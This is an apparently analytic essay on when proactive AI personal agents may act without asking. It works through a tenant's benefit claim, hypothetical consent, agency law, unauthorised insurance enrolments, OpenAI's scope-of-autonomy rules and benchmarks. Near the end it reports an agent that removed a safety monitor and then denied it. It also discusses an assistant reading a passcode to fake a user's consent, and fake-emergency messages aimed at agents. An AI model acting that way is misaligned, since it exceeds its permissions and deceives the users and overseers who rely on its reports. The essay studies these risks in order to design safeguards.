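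Under an opt-out organ donation law, relatives can learn little from a dead person's silence about whether they wanted to donate. The philosopher Michael Gill still defends such laws. He argues that if most people would want to donate, presuming consent frustrates fewer people's wishes than presuming refusal. Critics reply that taking organs from someone who didn't want to donate is worse than failing to take them from someone who did. Nobody can ask the dead what they wanted, so the case for guessing is much stronger for them than for a tenant, who can still be asked.

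### When "they would agree" carries weight

Enoch begins with an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion to survive. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion. There are two serious objections to saying that they may go ahead because the patient would have agreed, although that seems like the natural justification.

One objection to relying on imaginary agreement is that the power to consent has no effect until somebody uses it. The patient could have consented to the transfusion but didn't, and imaginary agreement seems to be no substitute. The other objection is that the imaginary agreement is unnecessary. If the transfusion is permissible because the patient would agree, and the patient would agree because they want to live, then the wish to live seems to justify the transfusion by itself.

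Enoch answers the second objection by pointing out that the patient might agree for many reasons, such as fear of death, love of their family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which one applies. The patient would agree in every case, so that fact can be what makes the transfusion permissible. Enoch compares this to explaining a biological process by saying that a substance dissolves in water. The substance dissolves because of its physical structure, but several structures would make it soluble, and the biologist doesn't need to know which one it has.

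Enoch's answer to the first objection depends on why actual consent matters. He adds two more unconscious patients, neither of whom would have agreed to the transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions for religious reasons. The other is a man who is terrified of needles and wishes he weren't. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but finds it more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist, even if both would benefit equally. Her refusal is part of who she is in a way that the man's fear is not.

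From this Enoch separates two things that people care about when they care about autonomy:

- Nonalienation: a person's life should follow their own deep commitments.
- Sovereignty: some decisions belong to a particular person, who should have the last word.

He illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. None of the father's deep commitments is at stake, but it's his dinner, and if he insists, she should pass the salt. Telling him that he would decline it if he thought more carefully doesn't answer his complaint.

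Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because a good guess about someone's commitments helps others respect those commitments. It doesn't serve sovereignty, because it can't replace the person's own decision. An unconscious patient can't decide anything, so sovereignty matters less. Once the patient wakes up, sovereignty matters again, and "you would have agreed" becomes a much weaker justification because the doctor can ask.

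Like the patient who has woken up, the tenant can be asked, at worst after waking at seven. Knowing that the tenant is saving for a deposit gives the assistant a good reason to prepare the claim and bring it up, but the decision is still the tenant's. Enoch also mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Many tenants may feel the same way about an assistant making a claim in their name without asking, and an assistant that only predicts whether they would agree will miss that resentment.

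Trivial acts need less evidence of consent. It's fine to touch a sleeping passenger's arm at the train's last stop, on the guess that they would want to wake up. An assistant can probably silence a phone during a funeral on the same basis.

Enoch's argument rests on intuitions about cases, and he admits he is unsure about several of them. He also warns that it may be dangerous to let the state judge which of its citizens' commitments are deep. That worry applies to a housing agency's system, and arguably to a technology company whose assistant has read all the tenant's messages.

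### Approval afterwards

Suppose the assistant files the claim at night and the tenant is delighted in the morning. The tenant can forgive the assistant, and can also adopt the claim as their own, which the law of agency calls ratification. A person who approves an act that somebody did in their name without authority is generally bound by it, as if they had authorised it from the start. This helps the housing office, which then knows the claim is valid.

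Later approval doesn't show that the assistant was right to file. When the assistant acted, it had only a prediction of approval, which is hypothetical consent again. Enoch also thinks later feelings don't settle the matter. A Christian Scientist might be glad to be alive after a transfusion and still have had her convictions overridden.

A tenant who learns of the claim from the first payment and does nothing has given little approval, and may not know that they can undo the claim. To get real approval, the assistant should tell the tenant exactly what it sent and make withdrawing the claim as easy as keeping it.

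### What the law makes of uninvited help

The doctrine of *negotiorum gestio*, the management of another person's affairs without a mandate, developed from Roman cases in which people had defended a lawsuit for an absent friend and wanted their costs back. It survives in the civil codes of much of continental Europe. A standard example is a neighbour who has a burst pipe repaired while the owner is abroad.

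The German Civil Code's rules apply only if the neighbour is dealing with the owner's affairs, on the owner's behalf, without any instruction or duty to do so. The neighbour can recover the cost only if they acted in the owner's interest and in line with the owner's actual or presumed wishes. If the owner is known to have refused, the neighbour cannot recover it, with a few exceptions such as urgent duties in the public interest. A neighbour who should have realised that the owner would object is liable for any resulting damage, even if they did the job carefully. Someone who acts to avert an imminent danger is liable only for deliberate harm or gross negligence.

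The code also requires the neighbour to tell the owner as soon as practicable and wait for a decision, unless waiting would be dangerous. Afterwards the neighbour must account for what happened and hand over anything received. Korea University's lecture notes, *Negotiorum Gestio*, describe the aim as ensuring that the helper neither loses nor gains.

The Study Group on a European Civil Code's *Benevolent Intervention in Another's Affairs* sets out common principles for Europe. Under these principles, a helper must mainly intend to benefit the other person and have a reasonable ground for acting. A helper who had a fair chance to discover the person's wishes and didn't take it has no reasonable ground. By that standard, the neighbour may call a plumber because they can't reach the owner, but the assistant has no reasonable ground to file because it could message the tenant.

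Not every civil-law country is so welcoming. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, Austria's code treats interference in another person's affairs as normally unlawful, and the common law has no general doctrine of negotiorum gestio. In an English case of 1886, *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance*, Lord Justice Bowen explained that the law doesn't force liabilities on people behind their backs. For example, you owe nothing to a stranger who cleans your windows unasked.

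The common law makes exceptions, mostly for emergencies. People who rescue a ship at sea can claim a reward. In 1874, an English railway company recovered the cost of stabling a horse that nobody had collected from the station. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907), the Supreme Court of Arkansas held that surgeons could charge a reasonable fee for operating on an unconscious man after a streetcar accident, although he died without agreeing to it. Duncan Sheehan argues in *Negotiorum Gestio* (2008) that these cases amount to an English version of the doctrine, which covers the helper's expenses and losses.

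The law is much less generous to sellers. Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, a person who receives goods they didn't order owes nothing, and not replying doesn't count as consent. If a trader adds an extra charge through a pre-ticked box, the customer can get the money back. A helper may recover costs because they acted to help. But if sellers could charge people who hadn't agreed to buy, they would have a reason to do it to everybody.

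Software can't claim expenses, so the rules on repayment have little to do with the tenant's assistant. They would matter if the assistant's maker charged a fee for each benefit the assistant claimed. The maker would then look more like the seller than the neighbour.

### Brokers who enrolled people without asking

HealthCare.gov is the US government's marketplace for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and most states use it. Many customers get help from licensed agents and brokers, who cost the customer nothing because insurers pay them a commission. The rules have long required brokers to get and document a customer's consent before looking up their records, enrolling them or changing their plan, but some brokers didn't do this.

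The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, explained how this was possible in *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026). Any registered broker could open a customer's record with a name and date of birth, and generally only had to attest, for example by ticking a box, that the customer had agreed. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), didn't check beforehand or routinely check later. DLA Piper (2026) reports that when CMS did audit the paperwork, it found that much of it lacked required information.

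These are the complaints that CMS confirmed, with yearly totals from Becker's Payer Issues' *Unauthorized ACA enrollment, plan change complaints up fourfold since 2023*:

| Year | Enrolled without agreement | Switched to another plan without agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48,787 | 17,761 | 66,548 |
| 2024 | 170,880 | 87,544 | 258,424 |
| 2025 | 270,521 | 29,083 | 299,604 |

The true number of cases may be higher, because people can't complain about something they haven't noticed. CMS didn't notify customers of new enrolments or plan changes beyond a general letter about eligibility, and some applications listed a dummy phone number or the broker's own. Government tax credits could cover the whole premium, so some people would never have seen a bill. Groups that GAO interviewed said some people found out when the tax authority wrote to them, or when they went to a doctor and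 learned their plan had changed.

People enrolled without their consent could lose access to their doctors or medicines, pay more for treatment, or have to repay tax credits because a broker had misstated their income. CMS could restore or cancel coverage retroactively and correct tax forms, but in October 2024 it was taking about 52 days to resolve a complaint about an unauthorised enrolment (CMS, 2024).

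In July 2024 CMS stopped brokers from changing the plan of a customer they weren't already linked to, unless the customer joined them on a call with the marketplace. Confirmed complaints about switching fell by two-thirds the next year. Complaints about new enrolments, which that rule didn't cover, rose by more than half. A further block in October 2024 applied only to applications without a valid Social Security number or immigration papers. Complaint years don't match plan years exactly, because people sometimes complain about a previous year's plan, but the pattern suggests that some brokers moved to transactions that still weren't checked. People also impersonated customers on the calls, and the call centre checked identity with facts that may be public.

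California, Georgia and New Mexico run their own marketplaces and use one-time passcodes sent to the customer. Officials in two of these states told GAO that unauthorised enrolment was not a significant problem there. CMS officials said the states' controls may be the reason, though GAO cautions that the states may differ in other ways.

The federal marketplace has adopted a similar check. CMS's *EDE Change Request (CR) 109* (2026) required a way for customers to authorise a broker themselves from 12 October 2026, such as a single-use code or link that expires within 15 minutes. The authorisation lasts for one plan year, or until the customer authorises someone else. Customers must also prove their identity in riskier cases, such as a new application, a new broker or an existing plan that costs them $30 a month or less. Brokers must still get consent before opening the customer's record.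 CMS's *HHS Notice of Benefit and Payment Parameters for 2027 Final Rule* (2026) also requires them to use a standard government consent form from the 2028 plan year.

The government went further in September 2026, when it stopped registering new brokers and announced that it was ending the coverage of more than 760,000 people whose enrolment it called unauthorised (Hughes, 2026, *CMS freezes new ACA broker registrations for 2027, culls ‘unauthorized’ enrollees*). But some of these people may have been glad of the insurance once they had it, and the government would repeat the brokers' mistake if it cancelled their coverage without asking them first.

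Checking consent also makes it harder to enrol. Langford (2026) reports in *New ACA identity checks delay health insurance enrollment* that the new checks have slowed sign-ups. In Massachusetts, one unanswered question had been enough to cut new enrolment by a third among the poorest applicants, so a code that expires in 15 minutes will probably keep out some people who want to be insured.

Most of the brokers' conduct was fraud for money, and an honest assistant has no such motive. But an AI agent could easily recreate the same weak arrangement, in which whoever acts for a person also records that the person agreed. A passcode alone doesn't solve this. If the tenant's assistant can read the tenant's texts and emails, it can read the code and enter it, and the housing office will record consent the tenant never gave. The request for confirmation has to reach the tenant by a route the assistant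 can't use.

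## Setting limits on what the agent may do unasked

Suppose the assistant asks properly and the tenant replies, "yes, help me with the rent". The tenant has consented, but hasn't said, for example, whether the assistant may send payslips to the housing office, accept an award that looks too low, or renew the claim next year. These questions may come up while the tenant is asleep, so the tenant and the developer need to settle some of them beforehand.

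### A scope with an end time

OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, called the Model Spec. In September 2025 the company added principles for agents that act in the world, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare such an agent to a consultant working under a written scope of work. The details are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version from October of that year. The agent and the user must share a clear "scope of autonomy", which defines:

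- which sub-goals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used
- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

OpenAI wants agents to record the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. For the tenant, it might look like this:

| Part of the scope | What the tenant agrees to |
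|---|---|
| Sub-goals | Check eligibility and fill in the claim form |
| Tools | Read payslips and the tenancy agreement; use the housing office's website |
| Cost | Nothing |
| Data | Send no personal details to any other site |
| Pause | Before submitting, or if the documents don't answer a question on the form |
| End | Friday at 6 p.m. |

The scope must include an end time. After it passes, the agent must stop until the user confirms a new scope, so forgotten permissions lapse. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope and obey any order to stop. The agent may not deceive, hack or acquire resources unless its instructions explicitly authorise this.

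In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the agent to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the agent says it will look for non-stop flights and a hotel near Canary Wharf for three nights, spend at most $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. The user can correct any of this in one reply, and the agent then doesn't need to ask about each booking.

That works because the traveller began the conversation. A proactive agent may have nothing to negotiate until it has found something to do. OpenAI also allows a product's design to set the scope, as when a programmer switches on a setting that applies code changes automatically. A personal agent's setup screens could also set the scope, but only if the user understands from them what the agent will do. Ortiz was pleased with her dot's unprompted messages, but her surprise suggests that she and the agent didn't yet share a clear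 understanding of its scope.

The October 2025 rules let an agent do little unasked. It should consider the user's long-term goals, but must never pursue goals on its own in ways the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the agent can suggest how to raise the matter, but must not message the colleague. By the same standard, the tenant's assistant could mention the housing benefit and offer a draft claim, but could not file it.

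### What changed in 2026

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. According to the release notes, the update clarified how models should relate to teenagers and respond to false premises, removed some outdated guidance, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes don't mention any change to the scope of autonomy.

A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that the company's models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. It also expands the guidance on side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and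 new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Some of the new guidance applies directly to the tenant's case. If the model sees an opportunity the user might want, it should check with the user. It may consider what the user would think after more reflection, and raise points the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's position here is much the same as Enoch's on hypothetical consent. The model also may not get around a restriction by having another agent do what the restriction forbids.

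OpenAI has loosened the principle that an agent should control and communicate its side effects. The principle used to be at the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, but is now at the "user" level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz was sad to see this, but reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change made no practical difference because users could already authorise side effects. It probably makes little difference to a tenant who has given no instructions, since the principle still applies by default. But developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also override user-level principles, and they may have other reasons for wanting an agent to ask less.

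Anthropic relies less on rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. But the constitution does limit initiative. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own if the people it works for have prohibited them or would prohibit them if asked.

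The two companies' tests can give different answers. OpenAI's scope rule depends on what the user has agreed to, so an agent can't file a claim that the tenant has never discussed. Under Anthropic's test, taken alone, the agent has to estimate whether the claim is high-stakes and whether the tenant would forbid it. This test can cover situations that nobody foresaw when writing a scope, but it requires guessing about people who haven't said what they want, which even employers with thousands of staff found difficult.

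### Should there be exceptions?

OpenAI's October 2025 rules require an agent to stay within its scope until the user or developer who set that scope approves a change. OpenAI says "no exceptions apply", even if a step outside the scope seems to be in the user's best interest. The agent can only explain the step it proposes and ask for approval.

This limit applies even when an agent is sure it's helping, because an agent that has misread the situation can be just as sure. If the tenant's assistant has overlooked a partner's income, it will be confident that the tenant qualifies and that filing would help. An exception for actions that seem clearly good for the user would let it file.

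OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives more general reasons for written rules. Intelligence alone can't determine how to trade one value against another, and published rules let people see whether a model's behaviour is intended or a mistake. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation. This last reason is weaker for a personal agent that has read years of the user's email, though it still won't know what the user and their partner decided over dinner.

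Emergencies are the hardest cases for the rule. If the tenant's claim is due at midnight during a long flight and the agreed scope ends with a draft, the assistant sends a message the tenant can't read, and the money is lost. German law is more flexible with the neighbour who finds a burst pipe. The rule is even harder to defend if someone describes chest pains to an agent and then stops replying. Few people would want the agent to hold off calling an ambulance because its scope covered only the calendar.

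An exception for emergencies would be easy to abuse. Anyone who can email a tenant can claim that the tenant will be evicted tonight unless their AI assistant transfers the rent to a new account. OpenAI tells its models to keep following their rules even when a message with less authority than those rules includes a claim that thousands of people will die. An exception for urgent cases in those rules would weaken that protection.

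False alarms are also a problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use an agent and one night 100 of them have an emergency that it could fix. The agent recognises 90 of these emergencies, but it also wrongly detects one for one in every 1,000 of the other users. It therefore oversteps its limits 90 times with good reason and about 1,000 times by mistake, or about eleven mistakes for each rescue. That might be acceptable if the mistakes were trivial and the rescues saved lives, but not if the agent sent a form to a government office each time it was wrong.

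A better solution is to include in the scope what the assistant may do in an emergency. The tenant could agree in advance that the assistant may freeze the card if the bank reports a suspicious payment and the tenant doesn't answer within ten minutes. The assistant then doesn't have to break its rules or decide for itself what counts as an emergency. Such a clause should depend on a signal that outsiders can't easily fake, permit only a step that the user can reverse, and require the assistant to immediately report what it did.

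Most users won't write clauses like this, so developers would have to include a few by default and explain them at setup. The pension studies suggest that many people would leave these defaults alone whether they liked them or not, which is a reason to keep them narrow. I would include calling for help when a life is at risk, but not filing paperwork before a deadline unless the user has agreed to it.

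### Keeping permission separate from predictions

A scope only works if the agent doesn't widen it by drawing conclusions from what the user does. Suppose the tenant has accepted the assistant's last twenty drafts unchanged. The assistant may reasonably conclude that the tenant likes its drafts, and then that the tenant wouldn't mind if it sent the next one.

Tang and colleagues prevent this second step by having the agent keep two records. One is its belief about the user, including the user's goals, needs and likely willingness to give permission. Anything the user does can change this belief, including accepting, rejecting or ignoring help. The other is the permission ledger, which changes only after a verified event, such as the user granting permission, changing its scope or withdrawing it. The survey writes the updated ledger as K(κ, *a*, *f*), where κ is the current ledger, *a* is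 the agent's last action and *f* is a verified permission event. The twenty accepted drafts aren't an input to this formula, so they can't add anything to the ledger.

Before the agent compares the benefits of different actions, it uses the ledger to rule out every action that it has no permission for or that carries too great a risk of severe harm. It then checks whether the best remaining action is better than staying silent.

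The order matters because an agent that weighed a lack of permission against the benefits of acting could decide to act anyway. If it valued filing the claim at $300 and subtracted $50 for acting without permission, filing would still come out $250 ahead. A larger benefit could outweigh a larger penalty too, so the agent would be most likely to act without the tenant's permission when the most money was at stake. With the ledger, filing isn't an option, so the agent compares only asking, offering a draft and saying nothing.

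Asking every time can be annoying. A human assistant whose boss had approved thirty identical parking permits would stop asking, and the boss would be glad. But the agent can use the past approvals to ask a better question: "You've approved this every time. Shall I renew it without asking from now on?" If the user says yes, the agent has explicit permission, with limits the user can see. OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec takes a similar approach to memory. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model should not store a one-off request as a lasting preference, and should distinguish what a user has told it from what it has inferred.

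The ledger's reliability also depends on who verifies the consent. The insurance brokers had a record of consent too, but they filled it in themselves. If the assistant decides whether the tenant's "sounds good" counts as permission and then writes the entry, the ledger only records the assistant's guess. Separate software should make the entry after the tenant confirms the exact action. I would make an exception for withdrawing permission, because stopping usually does little harm. The assistant should pause as soon as the tenant seems to want it to, and sort out the details later.

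### Reading freely, acting with approval

Personal agents often read in the background but need approval to act. The dot in OpenAI's television example works this way. By default, OpenAI's workspace agents for organisations similarly need a person's approval for actions that change something, though whoever builds an agent can adjust when it asks.

The division makes sense because reading usually changes nothing. If the assistant misunderstands the rules for housing benefit when it reads them, the tenant has lost nothing yet. But some reading also sends information out. OpenAI counts even a request to load a web page as a side effect if the request contains sensitive data.

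The Model Spec gives an example close to the tenant's case. A user gives their income and Social Security number and asks whether they qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit. The agent finds a page that offers instant verification if the agent loads a web address containing both numbers. Loading that address would give the user's details to whoever runs the site, even though it might look like reading. OpenAI wants the agent to keep looking and direct the user to the tax authority's own resources. A tenant who lets an assistant "look things up" has probably not thought about this risk, so permission to read should specify where the assistant may send personal details as well as what it may open.

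Treating every action alike is also too crude. Adding milk to a shopping list and filing a benefit claim both change something, but only the claim can bring a letter from an official. In the October revision, Cornelißen describes a better arrangement, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed, since that could mean fraud. In the same way, an assistant could renew the tenant's claim every year but ask first if the income on the form had changed.

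### When there are too many requests

Requiring approval for every action can make approval a weaker safeguard. OpenAI warns in the Model Spec that if an agent keeps asking about trivial actions, the user may get into the habit of confirming every request. The user then approves actions without checking them, a problem often called approval fatigue.

As an invented example, suppose an assistant asks the tenant to approve 40 actions a day, and each request takes 15 seconds to read properly. Reading them all would take ten minutes. If the tenant is willing to spend only two minutes, they will read eight requests and approve the other 32 without reading them. A harmful request in a random position then has a one in five chance of being read. If the assistant asked only about the four most serious actions, the tenant could read all four requests in a minute.

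The other 36 actions would then go ahead without a check, so the agent has to sort them correctly. If it classes a benefit claim as routine paperwork, it won't ask the tenant first. Developers should therefore not leave the sorting entirely to the agent. They could require approval for any action that spends money, sends personal details to someone new or is hard to undo, however the agent classes it.

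The agent can also ask permission less often by choosing safer methods, because it has less need to ask when a mistake is easy to fix. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the agent to delete old promotional emails, and the agent offers to archive them instead so that the user can get them back. It also proposes to show the user one list of newsletters before cancelling any. OpenAI prefers steps that the agent itself can reverse to steps that the user would have to reverse.

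Software can enforce some limits without the user's attention. Administrators of OpenAI's workspace agents can restrict the values an agent may enter when it uses an app. For a personal assistant, similar software could refuse any payment over $50 or to an unfamiliar account, however good the agent's reasons seemed. The user would see a request only if the agent tried to make a payment outside those limits.

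Limits built into software matter because models don't always follow written ones. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before revising the Spec in October, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An agent like that might also act outside its scope or misreport what it had done, so it should not be able to tamper with the software that enforces its limits and keeps the log.

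### When a permission reaches further than expected

Some people found that the permissions they gave Muse during setup allowed more than they expected. In Toronto, a buyer received a seller's address.

When people set up an agent, they usually decide which apps it may read and which it may use to send things, but they seldom decide which facts may go from one to the other. Someone who lets an agent read five sources and write through five channels has made ten choices but opened 25 routes for information. The agent might, for example, take the user's home address from a delivery account and share it in a chat with a stranger about a second-hand bicycle. The user may have had good reasons for connecting both apps and never thought about the two together.

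OpenAI's October revision has a principle for this called contextual integrity, which means that information suitable in one setting may be out of place in another. In the example Cornelißen describes, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. A home address needs the same care. The seller may well want the buyer to have it, but only after agreeing on a price and a time, and perhaps after deciding the buyer seems trustworthy. Nobody can take an address back once a stranger has read it, so an agent should ask before sending one, even if it has permission to handle the rest of the sale.

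The buyer can be harmed too. They may cross the city to collect a bicycle, only to find that the seller never agreed to the visit, and have to explain themselves to a frightened person at the door. The buyer didn't install the agent, may not know they were dealing with one, and couldn't have prevented this with any setting on their own phone. OpenAI asks its agents to avoid disrupting non-users as well as users, but a scope is an agreement between the agent and its user, so the buyer has no say in it. The developer has to protect the buyer's interests, for example by making the agent identify itself and confirm with its user before it invites anyone to a meeting.

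### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

If an agent buys something its user didn't want, the user will usually be the first to pay. The seller received an order from the user's account, paid for with the user's card, and has no way of knowing that the agent misunderstood. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to make a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions.

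An agent shouldn't have a single spending limit for both goods and travel, because travel bookings are often harder to undo. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive generally gives people 14 days to return goods they bought online, but this right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, its user might lose the return postage, but if it books the wrong flight, they might lose the whole fare. The agent should therefore be more cautious about booking travel than about buying goods.

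Whether the user can recover the money from the agent's developer is much less settled, and probably depends on the terms of service, the local law and what went wrong. A record of the limits the user set would be useful evidence. A user who set a limit of $200 and received a bill for $900 has a much stronger complaint than one who approved the $900 without reading the request. The second case is less clear-cut if the agent had sent 39 other requests that day, because of approval fatigue.

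There is a good argument that the developer should pay when its agent exceeds the recorded scope. The developer can fix the fault for everyone and spread the cost of mistakes across millions of users. If users always bore the loss, a company that takes a share of each sale, as Meta plans to with Muse, could profit from purchases that nobody wanted. Outside sellers can also influence what an agent proposes, since they write many of the pages it reads. A developer that promised to refund any purchase outside the recorded scope would have a reason to guard against both problems.

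## Weighing wrong action against doing nothing

Suppose the tenant has told the assistant that it may file benefit claims without asking first. The assistant finds one that would probably succeed and that the tenant would probably want. If it files and is wrong, the tenant may have to explain the claim to an official or pay money back. If it does nothing and is wrong, the tenant goes without the money. Either choice could be a mistake, so the assistant has to compare the two risks.

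### The break-even chance

Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles included a way to weigh acting wrongly against doing nothing. Horvitz had worked on LookOut, a program that read email in Microsoft Outlook and could open the calendar to draft an appointment when a message seemed to propose a meeting. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then used it to calculate whether acting or doing nothing had the better expected result.

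The same method needs three numbers for the tenant's claim:

- *p* is the chance that the claim is both wanted and correct.
- *B* is how much better off the tenant is if the assistant files a wanted, correct claim than if it does nothing.
- *H* is how much worse off the tenant is if the assistant files an unwanted or mistaken claim than if it does nothing.

Doing nothing has a value of zero. Filing brings a benefit *B* with probability *p* and a harm *H* otherwise, so its average value is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. This is positive when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the benefit and the harm are equally large, the assistant should file when it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is three times the benefit, it needs to be more than 75% sure.

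As an illustration, take a claim with *B* = $1,200 and *H* = $400. The break-even chance is 400/1,600, or 25%.

It is easy to put the wrong numbers into this formula. If there is an 80% chance that the tenant wants the claim and, separately, a 90% chance that the assistant has understood the rules, *p* is only 72%. *B* is what filing adds, which may be less than the whole award because the tenant might have claimed later without help. Many employees who hadn't joined their company's pension did so by themselves within a few years. If the tenant would have claimed next month, filing today gains one month's money.

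### Adding a question

In Horvitz's analysis, the program could also ask the user. Let *a* be the value of the time and attention a question takes from the tenant, and let *r* be the reply rate among people who would want the claim. If the assistant files only after a yes, asking is worth *rpB* − *a*. This formula leaves out *H* on the assumption that nobody says yes to a claim they don't want and that the assistant discovers any eligibility mistake before filing.

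With *a* = $5 and *r* = 0.6, the three options compare like this:

| Chance that the claim is wanted and correct | Stay silent | Ask | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **$0** | −$1 | −$392 |
| 10% | $0 | **$67** | −$240 |
| 30% | $0 | **$211** | $80 |
| 60% | $0 | $427 | **$560** |
| 90% | $0 | $643 | **$1,040** |

The assistant should stay silent when *p* is below about 0.7%, ask when it is between about 0.7% and 45%, and file when it is higher. Asking is better than staying silent when *p* is above *a*/(*rB*), which is 5/720, and filing is better than asking when *p* is above (*H* − *a*)/((1 − *r*)*B* + *H*), which is 395/880. Between 25% and 45%, filing would be better than staying silent, but asking is better still.

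Suppose that everyone who wants the claim replies, so *r* = 1. Filing without asking is then better only if the chance that the person wants the claim is above 98.75%. Asking secures every benefit that filing would and avoids the harm, so filing saves only the $5 cost of the question. The case for acting without asking therefore depends largely on people not replying. If four in ten of the people who want the money never reply, they each miss out on $1,200 when the agent asks, and filing starts to look attractive.

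The size of the harm also matters. If a wrong claim costs $10,000, perhaps because the tenant has to repay a large award, filing is the better choice only when the claim is more than about 95% likely to be right, even with the original 60% reply rate.

A designer who wants the assistant to help more people could therefore improve how it asks before letting it act unasked more often. If a clearer message at a better time raised the reply rate to 90%, asking would be the best option up to 76%. A reminder would also help. If 60% of those who missed the first message answered the second, the total reply rate would be 84%. Even if the two messages together cost $10, filing at once would be the better choice only above 66%.

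Because this tenant has already given permission, the assistant can also announce the claim, wait a few days, and file unless the tenant objects. Suppose 60% of tenants who don't want the claim say so in time. At a 45% chance that the tenant wants the claim, announcing and waiting is worth $447, compared with about $320 for either filing at once or asking and giving up. It remains better than filing at once until the assistant is about 98% sure the tenant wants the claim. However, the assistant needs enough time before the deadline, and an assistant without permission wouldn't have this option, because it would have to treat silence as consent.

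A question can also provide no useful information. Tang and colleagues point out in their survey that this happens when no possible answer would change what the agent believes, is allowed to do or would do next, although the question may still be polite. For example, if an assistant will file no matter what the tenant replies, asking only wastes the tenant's time.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum can't supply permission, so the assistant still has to check for that first.

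The sum also offsets one person's loss with another person's gain. Take 100 tenants, each with a 45% chance of wanting a correct claim. If the agent files for all of them, 45 gain $1,200 each and 55 lose $400 each, for a net gain of $32,000. If it asks them all first, 27 of those who want the claim reply and get the money, and the net gain after the cost of the questions is $31,900. The totals are nearly equal, but in the first case the agent has harmed most of the people it acted for. Many people would think that much worse. If we count a dollar lost as heavily as two dollars gained, the agent should ask when the chance that a tenant wants the claim is 62% or lower.

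An average can hide a rare but severe harm. *H* would be $400 if every wrong claim cost $400, but also if 99 in 100 cost $100 and the other cost $30,100. A tenant with no savings could absorb the $100 but not the $30,100. This is a good reason to rule out severe risks before doing the sum, as Tang and colleagues do.

Mistakes may also happen together. Suppose an agency's system pays 10,000 households and is 95% sure of each payment. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 500 households will be paid wrongly, and the number will almost never be far from that. But the 5% doubt might be about a single point, such as whether the system has understood a new rule on savings. Then there is a 95% chance that every payment is right and a 5% chance that all 10,000 are wrong. Both cases average 500 wrong payments, so a calculation based on averages gives the same result for each. But the agency could sort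 out 500 scattered errors, and probably not 10,000 at once.

The same goes for one person over time. An assistant that misreads the tenant's payslips will do so again next month and on every other form that asks for income. Weighing each filing separately assumes that the errors are independent, when several may come from the same mistake.

Finally, zero is too low a value for staying silent when waiting could settle the question. For example, if the deadline is six weeks away and the tenant's new contract arrives next Tuesday, the contract might settle it.

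### How well agents judge the moment

All of this depends on a good estimate of *p*. When researchers tested whether AI models can tell when a person needs help, the models raised false alarms and also missed people who did need help.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 500 hours of recordings of volunteers, mostly students, working on their computers. Models had to predict when the person would turn to an AI assistant. In *PASK* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026), models followed transcripts of 100 real sessions, such as work meetings and lectures, and decided at each turn whether to offer help. *ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) had models keep a user's calendar up to date by reading simulated chats with friends and colleagues.

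| Task | Who did it | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a person will seek AI help | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52% | 19% |
| Offering help during a conversation | Gemini-3-Flash | 22% | 17% |
| Offering help during a conversation | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 61% |
| Updating a calendar from chats | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 22% |
| Updating a calendar from chats | People | 0% | 2% |

The false alarm rate in the first row follows from the reported precision and recall. In the conversation test, the misses include offers of help that the judge found unsuitable.

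DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy of the untrained models in the first test, at 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 741 examples from the real recordings raised its accuracy from 57% to 74%. Training it on the same number of invented examples raised its accuracy only to 62%.

Even these figures overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because people needed help at about half the moments in the first test. Suppose that in ordinary use they need it at 50 moments in 1,000. With the error rates in the first row, the agent would speak up correctly at about 41 of those 50 moments and wrongly at about 500 of the other 950, so it would be right less than 8% of the times it spoke up. By the earlier calculation, an 8% chance of being right is enough to justify asking about a $1,200 benefit but far too low to justify filing for it.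 If the help were worth only $10, even asking would not be worthwhile.

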